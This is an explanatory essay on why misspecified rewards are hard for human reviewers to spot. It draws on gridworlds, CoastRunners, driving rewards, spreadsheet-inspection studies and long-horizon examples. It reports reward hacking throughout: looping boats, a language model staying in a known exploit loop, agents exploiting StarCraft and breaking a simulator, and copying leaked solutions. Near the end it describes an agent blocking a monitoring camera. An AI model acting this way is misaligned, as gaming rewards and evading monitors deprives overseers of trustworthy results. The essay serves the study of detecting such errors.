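# Which properties of a task make misspecified rewards hard for humans to spot

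## Misspecified rewards and the people who check them

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a driving simulator or a folder of program code. A rule called the reward function gives a numerical score to what the agent does or brings about, and training strengthens behaviour that scores highly. Designers use the reward function to define success for the agent, and they can get it wrong. A reward function is misspecified when behaviour that scores well under it can be bad by the intended objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down.

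Some misspecified rewards are obvious the first time the agent runs, while others get past the people who check them. Part of the difference may lie in the task: how many steps it takes, how many situations can arise, how rare the harmful ones are, how long the harm takes to appear, how well the checkers know the environment, and how much of it they can see.

### A boat race on eight squares

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of toy environments, including a boat race in which the designers want the boat to complete laps. The board has 25 squares, with walls filling the border and the centre to leave a ring of eight open squares. The middle square on each side of the ring has an arrow pointing clockwise. The boat moves one square at a time. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 points for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow.

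A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here means little more than the boat's position. An *action* is one of the four moves: up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the record of states and actions in one run. The *horizon* is the number of decision steps over which rewards add up. It is 20 in the version of the race that appears in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less:

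$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1}$$

Here r is the reward at each step, H is the horizon, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the formula is a plain sum. The Stanford notes *RL Basics* give the rule of thumb that discounting creates an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is about ten steps for γ = 0.9 and about a hundred for γ = 0.99.

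The boat starts in the top left corner and moves clockwise. It gains 2 on entering each arrow square (3 for the arrow, less 1 for the step) and loses 1 on entering each corner. In 20 steps it completes two and a half laps, for an undiscounted return of 10 × 2 − 10 × 1 = 10. If the boat instead moves back and forth between the corner and the first arrow, its return over 20 steps is also 10. The rewards arrive in the same order in both cases (+2, −1, +2, −1, and so on), so the discounted returns are equal too, at about 5.1 with γ = 0.9.

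*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes an environment in which a boat earns the maximum visible reward by rocking back and forth without going anywhere. The environment also tracks a true return that the agent can't see, and this behavior scores zero on it. An agent trained only on the visible reward learns to do this on its own.

### Reward errors and their look-alikes

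Leike and colleagues can measure the gap between reward and intention because they gave each environment both a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. They point out that in real applications the performance function is only implicit, and even the designer has no access to it. A reviewer, meaning anyone who checks a reward function or the behaviour it produces for errors, therefore has to compare the reward with something nobody has written down.

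Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward or a flaw in the environment. It reveals the error, but the error can exist even when no agent exploits it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran several language models on a text version of the boat race, with 50 steps per episode, without telling them the goal. In the run they illustrate, GPT-5-mini fell into the two-square loop after step 36 and carried on even though it had noted the oscillation in its written reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps under the same reward, so someone who had watched only that model would have judged the reward sound.

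*Expectation Alignment* (2024) counts a reward function as misspecified when the policy that the agent identifies for it fails to satisfy the user's expectations. Read literally, this means that whether a reward is misspecified depends on the agent. Reviewers are safer calling the boat-race reward faulty whichever model is playing, since the next model may find the loop.

A bug in the environment is a different fault from a misspecified reward, although the resulting behaviour can look much the same. Coding tasks show the difference. The agent receives a software repository as it stood at a past date, with a description of a problem to fix, and hidden tests of its work determine the reward. The tests only approximate a correct fix, and an agent that writes code to suit particular test inputs is exploiting the reward. But as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, a badly prepared environment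 can also leave later history in the repository, where the agent can look up the real solution. Better tests would not help there because the copied solution is correct, so the engineers have to remove the history.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a reward error followed by a simulator fault. Researchers built a benchmark on the strategy game StarCraft II and rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's races has shields that grow back, so the agents learned to let enemies recover and then hit them again. This was a reward error, since the shields were working as the game's makers intended. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) would count both faults as "misspecification", because it uses the term for mistakes in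 the environment and the training algorithm as well as in the reward. Using the term only for reward errors has the practical advantage of showing which part needs to be fixed.

The last case that can be mistaken for a misspecified reward is a sound reward that the agent has failed to learn from. Sometimes the agent is bad at the task. GPT-4.1-mini averaged about −19 on the visible reward in the boat race and −14 on the hidden measure. Both scores are poor, and they show no sign of an exploit. An agent can also be competent but pursue the wrong goal, which is more confusing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes systems that learn an undesired goal despite a correct specification, because that goal led to good performance in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a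 coin. During training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end.

The faults can also occur together, and a reviewer may not be able to tell from a bad result alone which one is present. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a designer's proxy that works in training but fails in new situations can produce failures similar to those of a wrongly learned goal. To tell them apart, a reviewer can compare the return of the bad behaviour with that of good behaviour in the same situation. If the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward is at fault.

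### CoastRunners

The best-known case of a misspecified reward is also one of the easiest to spot. Most people take the goal of CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game, to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

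The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its path to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

A viewer can recognise this as a failure from a few seconds of video. They need only a rough idea of what a race looks like, not knowledge of the scoring rule, and all of the faulty behaviour is visible on screen and keeps repeating. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented the circling, which is consistent with the failure being easy to spot.

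The researchers had much less to go on when they adopted the score. "Points for targets along the route" is a reasonable description of a reward for racing. Seeing the error required knowing that the targets reappear, that three of them are close enough together to hit by circling, and that circling earns more points than racing. The scoring rule includes none of these facts about the game. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the track had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been placed slightly differently, and they conclude that one has to examine the reward together with the whole environment. Watching people play would have given little warning, because nearly all of them try to finish the course, and for them score and progress rise together. Using the in-game score was also standard practice for benchmarks of this kind.

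DeepMind (2020) treats the case as an example of reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way so that an agent learns faster than it would from the final outcome alone. The targets were such rewards, and they changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

### The rule, the behaviour and the score

In CoastRunners, reviewers could inspect the reward as written, the behaviour it produced, and the agent's score. The written reward looked harmless, but the behaviour was plainly wrong. The agent scored a fifth higher than human players, so from the score alone it appeared to have mastered the game.

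In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and studied the reward functions of ten in detail. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. Sensible people would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of the nine the return was higher for the crash. They then calculated how often a car could crash before its return fell below that of staying parked. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

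The reviewers found these errors by doing a few lines of arithmetic on the written rule, using two trajectories they had made up, without running a car. Watching trained agents had apparently not been enough to reveal them. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent drove acceptably. That process probably catches blatant loopholes, and the review found none in this literature, but loopholes that merely limit performance are harder to notice in behaviour. The arithmetic requires the full rule, however, and only one of the ten papers stated its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and length of time step completely. The reviewers had to write to the authors for the rest.

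A misspecified reward can also be harder to spot when a paper reports measures such as how often the car collided, but not the return its agent earned. A reader then cannot easily tell whether collisions came from the reward or from incomplete learning. Eight of the ten papers clearly used shaping rewards, and only three of those eight reported return.

A score can mislead even when it measures the right thing. In another of the gridworlds, the designers want an agent that does not resist interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, but when Çağatan and Zhao read the trajectories, they found that the model had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

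How hard an error is to spot depends on what the reviewer inspects, because a property of a task may hide the error from one kind of inspection and leave it visible to another. A crash may be too rare to appear in a hundred recorded drives, but anyone can look up its penalty in the written rule. If a loop earns reward only because targets reappear, a reviewer can easily overlook it when reading the rule but would probably notice it on video.

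### Engineers, raters and auditors

Whether people spot a misspecified reward depends as much on who reviews it as on the task. At least three groups of people review rewards, and their conditions differ so much that findings about one group may not hold for the others.

Engineers who design rewards know the rule and can change it, but they are checking their own work and must often imagine behaviour that no agent has yet produced. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92 percent of 24 surveyed experts had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward for a simple gridworld, and 53 percent produced one whose best policy differed significantly from what the expert wanted. This is direct evidence about skilled people, though the task was tiny and the experts were writing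 their own rewards rather than looking for errors in someone else's.

Paid raters mostly judge outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, they compare or score a model's answers, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments and supplies the reward. An error that the raters overlook can therefore become part of the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists limited time, flagging attention and payment per example among the causes of mistakes. More time does not always prevent them. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which the paper cites, people missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries although they had no time limit. Those people were reading finished text, so the result is little guide to how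 often an engineer would overlook a loophole in a formula.

Auditors examine tasks and finished runs for signs of cheating, and much of this work now concerns language models whose rewards come from automated graders. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people who build or use such training tasks, and the interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key mark of quality. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Auditors also use AI. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four agent benchmarks used by the company Poolside were open to cheating, through leaked repository history or through web searches for reference solutions. Poolside's engineers removed the leaked history, ran an AI judge over every evaluation run, added a manual review and found no significant reward hacking.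 They had built the judge to detect those specific strategies, so the result is much better evidence against copied solutions than against exploits that nobody had thought of.

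## What it means for an error to be hard to spot

A misspecified reward is hard to spot when a given reviewer, with a given amount of time and set of records, is unlikely to find the error without raising too many false alarms. As CoastRunners showed, the same error can be easy to find with one set of records and hard with another. The definition limits false alarms because a reviewer who objects to every reward function catches every bad one but doesn't help distinguish bad ones from good ones.

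How hard an error is to spot is separate from how much harm it does, how easily an agent can exploit it, and how often the bad behaviour occurs. The CoastRunners loop was easy both to exploit and to spot on video. A fault that affects every run can go unnoticed for years if the results look normal, while someone reading the reward rule may find a fault that would show up once in a million runs.

### Four steps to finding an error

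Someone who watches an agent has to get through four steps to find an error in its reward. A case in which the reward leads to bad behaviour has to be among the cases under review. The evidence that something is wrong has to be visible in the record. The reviewer has to recognise the behaviour as bad, and then has to trace it to the reward and not to a simulator bug or an agent that is still learning. The chance of finding the error is the product of the four:

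$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{in sample}) \times P(\text{visible}) \times P(\text{recognised}) \times P(\text{traced to the reward})$$

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The division into steps is only a way to sort evidence, and reviewers may not think in these steps.

Suppose that a reward for speed makes a warehouse robot clip a shelf in one run out of a hundred, and a reviewer watches 30 runs. The chance that the robot clips a shelf in at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 0.26. Suppose also that the camera catches the moment 80 percent of the time, that the reviewer then recognises it as a fault 60 percent of the time, and that the reviewer blames the reward rather than the steering 70 percent of the time. The chance of finding the error is 0.26 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.09. These numbers are invented, but they show how the chance of finding an error can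 be much lower than the chance of passing any single step. In this example, watching more runs could help more than recognising faults better. A reviewer who recognised every clipped shelf on camera but still watched only 30 runs would raise the chance to about 0.15, while one who watched enough runs to be sure of including a bad one would raise it to about 0.34.

A reviewer who reads the reward rule goes through the same steps. The sample is the set of situations the reviewer thinks to consider, and the evidence is visible if the reviewer has the complete rule and the relevant facts about the environment. Recognition means working out what the rule rewards in each situation. Tracing the error to the reward is nearly automatic because the reviewer is already looking at it. When Knox and colleagues compared a crashing car with a parked one, they chose the situations themselves, but some of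 the evidence wasn't visible because the papers they relied on were incomplete.

Each task property should weaken some steps more than others. The table lists the effects expected from how the steps work, before looking at any measurements.

| Task property | Step most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | Recognised | Each action looks acceptable, and the error appears only when rewards add up |
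| Large state space | In sample | Reviewers can examine only a small share of the situations |
| Rare events | In sample | A modest number of runs may not contain the event |
| Delayed consequences | Visible | The harm arrives after the review window closes |
| Unfamiliar dynamics | Recognised, traced | Reviewers mispredict what an action will lead to, or what caused a result |
| Partial views | Visible, recognised | The record leaves out the evidence, or what remains looks legitimate |

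### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Psychologists have studied recognition more closely than the other steps, and their standard tool is signal detection theory. A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases flagged. The theory assumes that the reviewer gets some impression of how wrong each case looks and flags any case that looks worse than some *threshold*. In the simplest version, these impressions follow one bell curve for sound cases and another, with the same spread, for faulty ones. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations.

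Let c be the threshold, measured upwards from the average sound case, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The hit rate H and false alarm rate F are then:

$$H = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-c)$$

A reviewer with d′ = 2 and a threshold midway between the averages (c = 1) has a hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 16 percent. Raising the threshold by one unit (c = 2) lowers these rates to 50 percent and about 2 percent. The reviewer can still tell good from bad as well as before, but is more reluctant to object.

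Whether that reluctance is sensible depends on how much work false alarms create. If five out of 100 reward functions are faulty, reviewers using the midway threshold catch about four of them and raise about 15 false alarms, each of which an engineer has to investigate. With the stricter threshold, they catch two or three and raise about two false alarms. A team that's short of time might reasonably choose the stricter threshold, but it would then miss about half of its faulty rewards even though its reviewers are fairly good.

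A task property can therefore hide errors by making bad cases look more like good ones, which lowers d′, or by leading reviewers to raise their threshold for flagging a case, which tends to happen when errors are rare. We can't tell which has happened from the hit rate alone. Someone who flags cases by tossing a coin also has a 50 percent hit rate, but their false alarm rate is 50 percent too, so their d′ is zero.

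### How many errors people find

Much of the best evidence on error detection comes from spreadsheets, which, like reward functions, are formal rules that someone wrote to represent something in the world. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students look for them, first alone and then in groups of three. Working alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors and overestimated how well they had done. The groups reported 83 percent, but the meetings only pooled errors that members had already found alone.

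If the three members of a group had missed errors independently, pooling would have caught about 95 percent (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, so adding reviewers helps less than this calculation implies. However, Panko (2006) notes in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* that the gain from pooling came mainly from the errors that were hardest to detect.

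AI reviewers seem to share some of these blind spots. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off? (2026)* describes a benchmark of software bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code went into the product, and the other half were found only afterwards. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 80 percent of the bugs that the reviewers had caught and 64 percent of those they had missed.

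The 63 percent in Panko's experiment is close to the average of 60 percent that Panko (2016) reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, which covers nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues asked 113 business students to find eight errors in a spreadsheet only one page long. The students missed about half, and none found all eight.

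Detection rates for individual errors can differ widely from these averages. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, searched for 15 planted errors. They found 37 percent overall, but the rate for individual errors ranged from 2 to 58 percent. Detection rates for reward errors could vary as widely, so the average is a weak guide to how hard a particular one is to spot.

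Planted errors may also be unrepresentative, because experimenters tend to choose faults that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this by using 44 spreadsheets that students had built in an earlier exercise, which contained 97 accidental errors. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 54 of the 97, or 56 percent, which is close to the results with planted errors.

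People who inspect program code do no better. Panko's 2016 review puts the detection rate for a single inspector at 20 to 40 percent, while *Thinking is Bad* (2008) puts it at 40 to 60 percent, so the estimate depends on which studies are included. Even these figures may overstate how many errors people find in ordinary practice, since the inspectors had been assigned to find errors. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that Czerwonka and colleagues studied everyday code review at Microsoft and concluded that it does not find deep logic errors and is valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

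Experience helps people find errors less than most would expect. In one of the spreadsheet studies that Panko reviewed, experienced developers worked faster than novices but found nearly the same share of the errors. However, *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) cites a study by Bishop and McDaid in which industry developers were better than students at finding faulty formulas.

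Most of these figures are hit rates reported without false alarm rates, so they can't be converted into d′. One experiment gives limited evidence on both rates. In *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996), 72 students built a small spreadsheet to price the construction of a wall, and 27 of them got it wrong. Panko later had most of the students debug their own spreadsheets, without telling them which ones contained errors. Of the 19 students with faulty spreadsheets who took part, three fixed them and 12 changed nothing. No student with a correct spreadsheet changed it.

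A low hit rate with no false alarms is consistent with a strict threshold, although poor sensitivity could have contributed. Panko suspected that the same thinking that led students to make an error also kept them from seeing it afterwards. The comparison with the 63 percent in the 1999 experiment is loose because the tasks differed and the students in 1996 had to fix the error as well as notice it. The result is still worrying for engineers who check their own rewards.

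### Terms that are missing

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of software fault. A fault of commission is incorrect code, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus. A fault of omission is something the programmer forgot to include.

Both kinds occur in rewards. Many reward functions are weighted sums:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

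Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, each measuring something about the situation, such as distance travelled. A delivery robot might earn 10 points for each parcel and lose 0.1 points for each second. If the engineer wrote the time term with a plus sign, the robot would earn points by taking longer, and a careful reader could see the mistake in the formula. If the engineer forgot that parcels can break, the effect would be the same as giving damage a weight of zero, but the formula would look fine because no zero appears in it for a reader to question.

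Some of the best-known misspecified rewards are of this second sort. For example, neither boat race's reward included a term for getting round the course. It is unclear what share of all reward errors are of this sort, but there is reason to expect many, because a designer can include only the considerations that come to mind, while an agent's behaviour may affect any number of others.

Several studies suggest that people are especially bad at noticing omissions. Panko's 2008 paper on error types describes an experiment by Allwood in which students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. They caught 83 percent of their slips in execution, such as botched calculations, without prompting, but noticed none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps made up only 9 percent of all errors but 29 percent of those left at the end. The paper also states that participants in the 1999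 spreadsheet experiment detected omissions much less often than other errors, though it gives no figure. In the wall experiment, 17 of the 30 errors were omissions, and in 11 of those, participants overlooked that each crew had two people.

In Anderson's experiment, by contrast, the planted error that participants found most often, at 58 percent, was a formula that omitted a variable. The results may differ because "omission" means different things in the two groups of studies. When a formula omits a variable, the rest of the sheet may still show that the variable exists. But the sheet may contain no sign of a whole requirement that the builder left out, and Panko considers such an omission unlikely to be detectable from the spreadsheet alone.

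Aurigemma and Panko's results for accidental errors fit this explanation. Students found 69 percent of the errors in which the builder had the right plan but entered it wrongly, and only 48 percent of those in which the plan itself was wrong. The first figure rests on 16 errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Errors seem easier to spot when they leave something on the page that looks out of place. If the delivery robot's reward listed a damage sensor among its inputs but never used it, the mistake would be easier to catch than if the reward's writer had never thought about damage.

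Research on perception offers a possible reason why absences are hard to spot. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, note that people are slower and less confident when they report that something is absent from a display than when they report that it is present. The companion paper *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* explains that people can sense a thing that is present but have to infer an absence, by reasoning that they would have noticed the thing if it had been there. Reading a formula is very different from looking at a faint image, but the inference is similar, because a reviewer can notice that a damage term is missing only by first expecting one.

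AI reviewers also struggle when the standard of correctness is not written down. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs on every attempt. Other functions broke only unstated conventions of their field, for instance by dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the industry counts the actual days. Four AI models caught these errors between 0 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. The experiments were small and had no human participants, but reward reviewers routinely face the same situation because their objectives are largely unwritten.

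### Behaviour as a second chance

Spreadsheets and program listings may seem poor stand-ins for rewards, because a reward trains an agent whose behaviour people can watch. If that behaviour regularly reveals errors, as it did in CoastRunners, the detection rates from inspection studies underestimate how often people would spot a misspecified reward.

Aurigemma and Panko point out that programming errors often produce conspicuous failures such as crashes, while spreadsheet errors usually just produce wrong numbers, which users may not recognise as wrong. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, found that people working on statistics problems caught 25 of their 56 errors, most commonly by noticing that a calculation had produced an extreme value. An agent in training may expose errors better than an ordinary calculation does, because training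 pushes it towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour that no tester had thought of.

However, watching results also has weaknesses. Panko (2006) cites two earlier studies in which people who judged results by eye were poor at spotting even large errors. He also points out that testing by results requires an "oracle", an independent way of knowing the right result. Common knowledge is enough to judge a boat race, but someone reviewing a chip layout or a long legal analysis may have nothing comparable to check against.

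Basili and Selby directly compared reading code with running it. They gave 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students small programs containing 34 faults in all. Some participants read the code, worked out what it did and compared that with a written specification. Others derived test inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked its output. The professionals found more faults by reading the program than by running it, and neither group of students found more by running it. The programs contained no comments, which should have put the readers at a disadvantage.

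The experiment is an imperfect guide to rewards because both methods relied on a specification, which reward reviewers lack, and because the testers had to think up their own inputs, whereas an agent finds its own way to a high score. But when Basili and Selby asked participants what share of the faults they had found, the readers gave the most accurate estimates and those who had tested from the specification gave the least accurate. A reviewer who has watched many good runs may similarly have little idea of what those runs failed to reveal.

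So the objection holds only for some tasks. Suppose that reading a reward catches 60 percent of errors. If watching the agent would independently catch 95 percent, as it might for an error as blatant as the boat's, the two together catch 98 percent. If watching catches only 9 percent, as in the warehouse example, the total is about 64 percent, so watching adds little. Even that small gain assumes that the two checks are independent, which is doubtful when one person does both. An engineer who forgot that parcels can break may not look at the parcels in the video either.

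The evidence on omissions suggests that reviewers should list the outcomes that would count as good or bad before they read the reward formula, then look for each one in it. Reviewers who begin with the formula are likely to check the terms it contains, whereas comparing it with a list makes a missing term easier to see. They should probably write the list before consulting any AI tool. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs containing planted problems, and some of them started from a review written by ChatGPT. Those developers concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed to. They found more of the minor problems than developers working unaided, but not more of the serious ones.

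The need for an oracle suggests that reviewers who watch an agent's behaviour should decide what a good run looks like before they see the agent's score. In CoastRunners, the description could have been one line, "the boat finishes the race."

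## Long horizons: errors that appear when rewards add up

A task's horizon is the number of steps over which rewards add up. It is separate from delay, which is the time before an action's effect shows, and from the length of the record a reviewer has to read. A heating controller that sets a valve every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, but each setting takes effect within the hour, and a chart of the day's temperatures fits on one page. Approving a 20-year mortgage is one decision whose result may take years to appear. If an AI model writes a 300-page contract and the reward scores only the finished text, the horizon is one step, but the reviewer has to read all 300 pages.

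A long horizon can make a reward error hard to spot because people tend to judge situations one at a time, while the agent maximises the sum of rewards. A plan can also be bad even if each step looks acceptable. And long tasks usually leave long records, in which the evidence of an error may be scattered.

### Judging situations one at a time

The most direct evidence comes from the gridworld experiment in which Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to write a reward. The task, Hungry Thirsty, lasts 200 steps. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water is in another, and walls block some moves. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The intended objective is to spend as many steps as possible without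 hunger.

The experts had to choose a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, had to train at least three agents, and could win a small bonus if their final agent ranked in the top ten. The term "expert" is used somewhat loosely here, since seven were advanced undergraduates, but all of them had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

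Booth and colleagues worked out the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy avoided hunger as effectively as the best policy for the task. 83 percent of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 percent passed when they were as far apart as possible.

A reward function from participant P23 shows why the length of the horizon matters. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These numbers look reasonable because the best state earns the most and the worst state earns the least.

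The error appears when you add up the rewards. To simplify, suppose thirst always comes exactly ten steps after a drink, instead of at random. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. The table shows what an agent earns by going back and forth between food and water, at the shortest and longest distances in P23's grid.

| Part of the round trip | Reward per step | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
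|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food (only hungry) | 0.5 | 3 steps, 1.5 | 9 steps, 4.5 |
| Eat until thirsty (neither) | 1 | 7 steps, 7 | 1 step, 1 |
| Walk back (hungry and thirsty) | −0.05 | 3 steps, −0.15 | 9 steps, −0.45 |
| Drink (only hungry) | 0.5 | 1 step, 0.5 | 1 step, 0.5 |
| Whole trip | | 14 steps, 8.85 | 20 steps, 5.55 |
| Average per step | | 0.63 | 0.28 |

When the food is 3 steps away, trips to it earn more than the 0.5 for staying at the water, so the agent eats. At 9 steps, the agent earns more by staying and never eating. The switch comes between 4 and 5 steps in this simplified version. The trips are better under the intended objective at either distance, because even the long one includes a step without hunger.

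Someone who added up only a few steps would miss the problem. If we count from a drink, the first ten steps of the long trip earn 5.5, while ten steps at the water earn 5. Over the full 20 steps, the trip earns 5.55 and staying at the water earns 10.

The experts talked aloud as they worked, and 83 percent of them chose numbers by weighing how good each state was in itself. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues concluded that this neglect was the main cause of the invalid rewards, though they inferred this from transcripts and did not test it separately. P23, who did mention accumulation, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could lead the agent to collect points at the water instead of looking for food, and then submitted a reward with that flaw. Knowing about the problem in general was evidently not enough to spot it in a particular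 reward. To do that, a reviewer has to add up the rewards over time, which depends on distances and thirst rates that the four numbers don't include.

The sum also depends on the discount factor. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it avoided hunger for about 94,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. Slower learning, rather than a worse optimal policy, may explain some of that gap. Even so, a reviewer who sees a reward without its discount factor is missing part of what determines the agent's behaviour.

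Every participant faced the same 200 steps, so the experiment does not show that longer horizons make errors harder to spot. Grid size did vary, and at the greatest distance, 4 of 12 rewards were valid on a 6×6 grid, compared with 10 of 18 on a 4×4 grid. But the researchers did not assign the sizes at random. They switched to the smaller grid after seeing the first 12 participants struggle with the larger one. The numbers are also small. If grid size made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 28 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

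The experts checked only their own work, but they had chances to notice their mistakes because each tried about four different rewards on average.

### When a stepping stone pays too much

In Hungry Thirsty, drinking is a means to eating, but P23's reward function rewarded it as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight error of this kind can make the policy that is best under the agent's reward the worst possible one for its designers.

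Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where it gets no reward and has only a small probability ε of leaving on each step. It then reaches an "instrumental goal", which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A round trip then takes about 102 steps, nearly all of them spent waiting in the common state, and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, which is the worst any policy can do.

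Suppose a designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 to encourage progress. The round trip now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 on every step. An agent that maximises this reward will stay there permanently. A reviewer who read "5 for getting halfway, 100 for finishing" would probably find the ratio reasonable, because the reward doesn't include the long wait that makes finishing worth less per step than staying.

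Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make this possible. The first is that some states offer high reward but can't be visited often. The second is that other states, which the agent can visit often, are valuable because of where they lead but earn well below the average reward. Hungry Thirsty has both properties when the food is far from the water. The researchers prove that even slight confusion of means with ends leads to the worst policy when M is large enough and ε small enough, but only in their three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to future work.

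People can introduce the same error without writing a reward. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may be thinking of their health, but a system that learns from the choice may conclude that they like vegetables. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where people compare pairs of short clips and take into account where each clip seems to lead. A standard method for learning rewards then treats steps towards a good outcome as good in themselves. If each clip covers a single step, the learned reward consists entirely of expected future reward. Checking the comparisons one by one would not reveal the error, because each is sensible.

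### Bad plans made of acceptable steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward hacks that take a single action from those that need several. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy, and at least two of the strategy's steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return.

One of their toy environments illustrates the definition. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can get both boxes into the hole and earn nearly twice as much. Blocking the camera earns no points itself, but it keeps the run from ending after the first box.

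Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step reward hacks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can undermine the checks on later ones. The third reason, to which they give most weight, is that training can discover plans no human understands, as with a celebrated move in Go that top players first took for a blunder. They also suspect that several steps are harder to evaluate than one step of the same total length, because each can depend on how the environment responded to the last. They support these claims only with argument, since their experiments tested whether agents learn multi-step hacks and did not ask people to look for them.

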